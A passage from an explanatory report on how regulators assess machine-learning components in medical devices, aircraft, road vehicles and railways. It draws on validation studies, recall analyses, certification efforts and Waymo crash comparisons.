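If the FDA authorises this plan with the device, the maker can release any retrained version that passes, without another submission. Adding a second disease or extending the device to children would fall outside the plan. Other makers who use the device as a predicate must compare their products with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated under the plan. This limits the drift that chains of predicates can cause.

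The model stays frozen between releases, so the evidence for each version still concerns a fixed product, but the regulator now also assesses the procedure for replacing it. This is a fairly clear example of changing certification practice rather than choosing analysable models, since the procedure works equally well for a decision tree and a deep network.

The plan depends on its test, and a maker can defeat the test by repeating it. If an unacceptable version has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, a maker who tries 20 such versions on fresh samples has a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass. A sound protocol has to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one.

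Generative AI would strain this arrangement further because its output can vary for the same input. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises an FDA discussion paper that suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on doctors' training. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and the FDA is taking comments on it until 19 October 2026.

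### How much validation the devices had

IDx-DR and the MASAI software have far better evidence than most devices on the list. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical study reported in the public documents for 505 of the 903 devices (56 per cent). For 218 devices, the documents recorded that there had been no study, and for the other 180 they had no information either way. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised, and another 41 were prospective, meaning that researchers recruited patients for the study instead of using stored records. The documents for more than half of the 505 did not include the study design. Fewer than a third of the studies had results reported by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

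Trials that test whether patients benefit are even rarer. Lunde linked 34 of 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and found three that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

Public summaries often omit the type of model as well. In a count of 1,016 devices at the end of 2024, just over half of the summaries mentioned machine learning, deep learning or convolutional networks. Most of the others used only general terms such as "AI", and about one in six gave no detail about the AI. Makers send the FDA much more than they publish, so an omission from a summary does not prove that the evidence is missing. In its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA encourages makers to put more in their summaries.

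### Recalls

A recall can be a software correction, a new warning or a removal from the market. Two groups have examined whether poorly validated devices are recalled more often.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. About 43 per cent of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Part of this difference arises because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. Estimates that allow for this still show an early peak, with about 3.4 per cent of devices recalled in their first year and 3.1 per cent in the next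 two years combined.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the 903 devices from the earlier study. Makers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The unadjusted comparison again favours validation, since makers recalled 2.6 per cent of devices that had a clinical study and 7.8 per cent of those without one. However, they also recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that included hardware and only 2.1 per cent of purely software devices. After adjustment for this and other factors, devices with no information about a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the interval, from 0.84 to 3.52, is consistent with no difference.

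Hardware may also explain part of the result from Lee and colleagues, who did not adjust for it. They found that publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. These companies may sell more scanners and other machines, which can fail for reasons unrelated to a model. Ren and colleagues, on the other hand, adjusted for user-reported problems. If weak validation leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment would hide part of the harm from weak validation. The studies make it plausible that validation prevents recalls, but they do not establish it.

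Recalls are also a poor measure of a model's accuracy. IDx-DR missed one case in eight in its trial, so if it still misses one in eight, it is performing as its label describes. If its accuracy fell at one clinic, someone would have to notice before it could be recalled.

Neither study recorded whether a model was interpretable, and there appears to be no comparison of recall rates for interpretable and opaque devices. One would be hard to make because so many summaries omit the type of model. The record therefore cannot settle whether Rudin was right to prefer interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, but it does show that the FDA accepts opaque ones on evidence of performance.

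### What other sectors could borrow

Medicine can rely on performance tests because it tolerates error rates high enough for a trial to measure. Early retinopathy missed at one screening can often be caught at the next, whereas a car that misses a pedestrian has no later chance to correct the error. Doctors also check most outputs before they can cause harm. A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, and a specialist examines everyone IDx-DR refers, but nobody else checks the patients IDx-DR clears until their next appointment.

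Clinical evidence of this kind would suit functions in other sectors that tolerate similar levels of error, such as the airport sign reader when it only informs pilots. Developers in any sector could also copy the methods of the IDx-DR trial, in which an outsider locked the software, ordinary staff operated it, and the analysis included a worst case for missing results. Change control plans are harder to transfer because they save effort only if the maker can repeat the test after each retraining, which is impractical when the error limit is very low.

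Clearance also covers only a stated use. The 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR was for use with one model of camera, on adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why such limits matter. Google's mammography software detected more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 stored British mammograms. The researchers then installed it at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. They had to reset the score at which it flags a mammogram because the new images differed too much from the earlier ones.

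## Learned components in aircraft, road vehicles and railways

Regulators have authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, but civil aviation may not yet have one approved learned component. Driverless taxis that rely on neural networks carry paying passengers every day. The difference between aviation and road transport comes mostly from what each sector requires before a vehicle enters service.

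### Neural networks on a NASA F-15

Aircraft flew with learned flight controls long before anyone tried to certify such controls for civil use. In the 2000s, NASA fitted a modified F-15 with a neural network that continued learning in flight, hoping to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. The system compared the aircraft's response to the pilot's inputs with the intended response, and the network used the difference to correct the commands to the control surfaces.

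John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 on flights in which the team imitated damage by freezing one stabilator, which is half of the horizontal tail. With one half stuck, a command to pitch also makes the aircraft roll. Pilots flew in formation with the network on and then off. The network generally improved the pitch response, but it also made the aircraft prone to roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's motion reinforce each other.

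The flights set no precedent for approval, since this was a research aircraft with a test pilot. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA and EASA will at first consider only a simpler case, models that stay fixed in service.

### A cruise-altitude adviser

The FAA has made the most progress with a modest function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. Because the pilots decide whether to follow the advice, it needs only level D assurance. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operational design domain, data and training. They then agreed how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper, the document in which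 it settles questions raised by a novel design.

Kyle Ford of Collins said at an industry panel that the function was not a new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path. The work with the FAA took more than a year, according to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025).

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that learned algorithms can be certified under existing processes. The issue paper supports a weaker claim, because it settles what evidence an applicant must provide but not whether a particular product meets the rules. The FAA must still make that finding, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report one.

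The function is also unusually easy to check because, as with ACAS Xu, engineers can already calculate the right answer and so can label as many test cases as they like. If they tested a million representative cases and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below three in a million. Labelling a million independent encounters between aircraft would be much harder.

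### The traffic detector that EASA expected to certify

Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on the W-shaped process, has a more ambitious product that uses cameras to detect nearby aircraft and alerts the pilot. AIN (2025) describes two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both intended for level C. By June 2025, the FAA and EASA had completed two of their four planned audits.

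Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the company trains its model on one dataset, verifies it on a separate one, then locks it. To collect images, the company flies its own aircraft and helicopter over varied terrain in Europe and the United States. The product also uses radio signals from aircraft that broadcast their positions, so the network matters most for detecting aircraft that don't. Gouverneur gave no detection rate.

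Collecting encounters is slow. Jon Damush, who spoke on the same panel as Ford, said that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters to train its own detection system. Even if a detector missed none of 17,000 independent test encounters, the developer could conclude only that its miss rate was below about 1.8 in 10,000.

The formal process was under way by April 2022, when, according to Daedalean, the FAA produced an issue paper and EASA a certification review item. The expected certification date has since moved at least twice. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, and Gouverneur later told Scerri that the target was the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* then reported that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, forecast that a traffic detection system could be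 certified early in 2026.

A search on 7 October 2026 found no announcement that EASA or the FAA had certified it. In its paper for the September conference, EASA still described AI assistance to aircrew as something industry was exploring, and named no approved product. An authority could have approved one without publicity, but the company would have had strong reason to announce it, since Gouverneur had said that certification would be "practically writing history". Destinus (2026), which works on both defence and civil aviation, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January and says the team will continue its civil work.

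Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that runway-overrun warnings might be the first AI application, ahead of traffic detection. EASA has since approved such a system for the Embraer E2 airliner. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) says that the system uses "predictive algorithms", but that phrase does not establish that any part of it was learned, since an algorithm can also use ordinary physics to predict where an aircraft will stop.

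### What an aviation approval would rest on

Until EASA finishes its rules, it is handling early applications case by case, through special conditions and similar documents based on its concept paper. EASA initially excludes learned items at assurance levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA will not accept less rigour for a network only because it is part of a larger system. A developer who surrounds a network with monitors therefore cannot assume that the network will need less evidence.

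The FAA has a different worry. It thinks the draft joint standard pays too much attention to how developers build a model and too little to the finished product. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and show that the installed system meets them:

- **Precision:** how closely the output matches the expected output in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its operational design domain and outside it.
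- **Expected error:** a statistical estimate of the error in use.
- **Confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good the model's output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

Some analysable models would have an advantage under this approach. For example, the developer of a Lipschitz-bounded network could prove a limit on its sensitivity, while other developers would have to estimate it. For the traffic detector, expected error and data completeness would be harder to demonstrate, and no choice of model would be enough to demonstrate them.

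### Type approval for automated lane keeping

Most countries outside North America use type approval for cars. The maker submits a vehicle type, an authority or its appointed technical service examines it, and other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the result. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, was the first binding international regulation for a system that drives while the person at the wheel does something else. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. An amendment later raised the system's maximum speed from 60 to 130 kilometres an hour.

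The regulation specifies what the car must do and leaves the type of model to the maker. Its original rule for a slower car that cuts in ahead is precise enough to calculate. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows the system 0.35 seconds to react and assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

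An assessor can judge a test of this rule without knowing the car's software. But track tests are few, and thirty successful runs would still be consistent with the car failing almost one time in ten. The authority therefore also audits the maker's safety analysis and development process. The system must hand control back to the driver when it reaches its limits, and stop the car if the driver does not respond.

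Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021. Such systems commonly use neural networks to interpret camera images, but the approval covers the vehicle's behaviour as a whole, not the safety of any individual network.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, due for a vote in June 2026, would extend the method to vehicles that may have no driver to take over. The maker would have to present a safety case and pass an audit of how it manages safety, including how it finds hazards, tests changes and responds to incidents. The authority would check the safety case with track and road tests, and the maker would have to monitor the vehicles in service and report problems. A regulator would have to accept or reject this safety case, unlike the assurance cases for SMIRK and the sign reader, which were research exercises.

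### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American carmakers certify that each of their vehicles meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before sale. The standards cover matters such as brakes and crash protection, but none includes a test of how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. Some states add conditions. California, for example, requires permits to test and deploy driverless cars.

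One recall followed two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023. A driverless Waymo taxi hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle across two lanes, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, because the pickup was not facing the direction in which the two trucks were travelling. Waymo has published neural networks for predicting motion, but it did not identify the model at fault.

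Waymo designed and tested the new software, had installed it across its whole fleet by 12 January 2024, and filed the recall, covering 444 vehicles, in February. No authority had to approve the software before installation. UN Regulation 156 is stricter, requiring carmakers to have an audited process for software updates and to check whether each update affects an existing approval.

Every car in the fleet ran the same software, so the second car failed in the same situation as the first. Counting the two crashes as independent events would therefore overstate the evidence they provide about other situations.

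### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis now have a long service record, which learned components in aircraft do not yet have. In one of the largest peer-reviewed comparisons, Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove with nobody behind the wheel through January 2025. They took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA and the mileage from Waymo. They compared the cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places.

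| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or worse | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Collision between vehicles at an intersection, with an injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Collision between vehicles at an intersection, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The researchers also found fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no significant increase in any of the 11 crash types they examined. The researchers all work for Waymo, which has an interest in the result, but the crash reports are public, so others can repeat much of the analysis.

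Crash figures are harder to establish for human drivers than for driverless vehicles, because companies must report even minor driverless crashes, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. The researchers adjusted their injury figures for this underreporting, so part of the result depends on the size of the adjustment. The gap in serious crashes depends less on the adjustment, because fewer of those crashes are missing from police records.

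The comparison group also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right group for estimating how many injuries a switch to driverless taxis would prevent, but it is too lenient for the standard that UN regulators have adopted, which is whether the system avoids the crashes that a competent and careful driver would avoid.

Independent evidence is more mixed. In 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared about 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most situations, but 5.25 times the odds of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and almost twice the odds when turning. Their sample mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist the driver, and they had no mileage data for each condition, so these odds do not describe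 Waymo's fleet.

### What the record leaves open

Deaths are too rare for the Waymo comparison to show whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the average American rate, 0.6 deaths would be expected in the 56.7 million miles compared, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 54 per cent chance of completing that distance without a death. The distance is about a fifth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

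The record also spans many versions of the software. Suppose human drivers would average two serious crashes over the distance each version covers before it is replaced. A version only as safe as those drivers would still have a 14 per cent chance of having none. The combined record is some evidence of the company's ability to release good versions, but much weaker evidence of how safe the latest one is.

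The school district in Austin, Texas, complained in 2025 that Waymo cars were driving past buses that had stopped for children. It reported five more incidents after Waymo updated the software to correct the fault. Waymo then recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December. These incidents don't contradict the crash comparison, since a car can pass stopped buses many times without hitting a child.

A crash rate measures the whole driving system, so it cannot show how well one learned component works. Waymo's cars combine neural networks with laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and conventional checks, and remote staff can advise them. If retraining made the pedestrian detector worse, the laser scanner might catch most of the extra misses, and the crash rate would hardly change. The weakness could appear when the company moved to a city where heavy rain interferes with the scanner. A carmaker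 that bought the same detector for a car with only cameras could not rely on Waymo's record.

### Obstacle detection on open railways

Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, mostly without systems for recognising objects on the track. Their operators keep people off the track with fences, tunnels and platform doors, and conventional signalling keeps the trains apart. An ordinary railway has level crossings and long stretches that anyone can reach, so a driverless train there needs a system to detect the people and obstacles a driver would look for.

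Long stopping distances make it difficult for trains to detect obstacles in time. A train travelling at 160 kilometres an hour and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop. At that range, a person half a metre wide is about eight pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 10-degree horizontal field of view. At 25 kilometres an hour, the train stops in about 34 metres, which is why some researchers have started with slow freight trains and shunting yards.

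European railway rules give the applicant three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Learned obstacle detection has no established code of practice. The human driver is an obvious comparison, but someone must first measure how reliably drivers spot obstacles. An explicit estimate can use a target of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for technical failures that lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the same figure as in aviation.

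In Germany, Siemens Mobility led safe.trAIn, a publicly funded research project that began in 2022 and worked on the safety argument for a driverless regional train with learned obstacle detection. The project did not end with approval to run such trains in passenger service. Its partners had to develop methods for testing the detector and arguing for its safety before an authority could assess a complete application.

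In 2023, Mario Gleirscher, Anne Haxthausen and Jan Peleska estimated the hazard rate of their design for slow freight trains. The design combines a voter with three modules, each of which has two detection channels. They found that the hazard rate could be acceptable in some settings, assuming, among other things, that the modules are independent.

That assumption carries most of the weight, because snow that covers an obstacle could hide it from all three modules at once.

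### How the sectors compare

| Sector | Status of learned components | Main basis for the decision | Part played by measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | No approval announced by 7 October 2026 | Development process and tests, at level C or below | Tests before approval |
| Cars under UN rules | Allowed inside approved systems | Audits, tests of behaviour and, for lane keeping, a driver who can take over | Tests before approval and reports afterwards |
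| American driverless taxis | In public service | The maker's own certification, with permits in some states | Crash reports and recalls after deployment |
| Open railways | Research and trials | Comparison with an existing system or an estimate of risk | Tests in trials |

None of these systems makes approval depend on a particular class of model. Containment matters in all of them, whether through a pilot, a driver, a limited service area or a fence. The American road system has produced by far the most outcome data because it lets companies put vehicles into service before such data can exist. Other road users share the risk while the evidence accumulates.

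Aviation could collect field data with less risk by starting with advisory functions. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would together fly three million hours in a year. If a network that advises pilots on cruise altitude made no serious error in that time, its error rate would be below about one in a million hours. But an airline would have to check the network's advice against the original algorithm, because a pilot who follows slightly wrong advice may never notice. The count of hours would also restart whenever Collins retrained the network.
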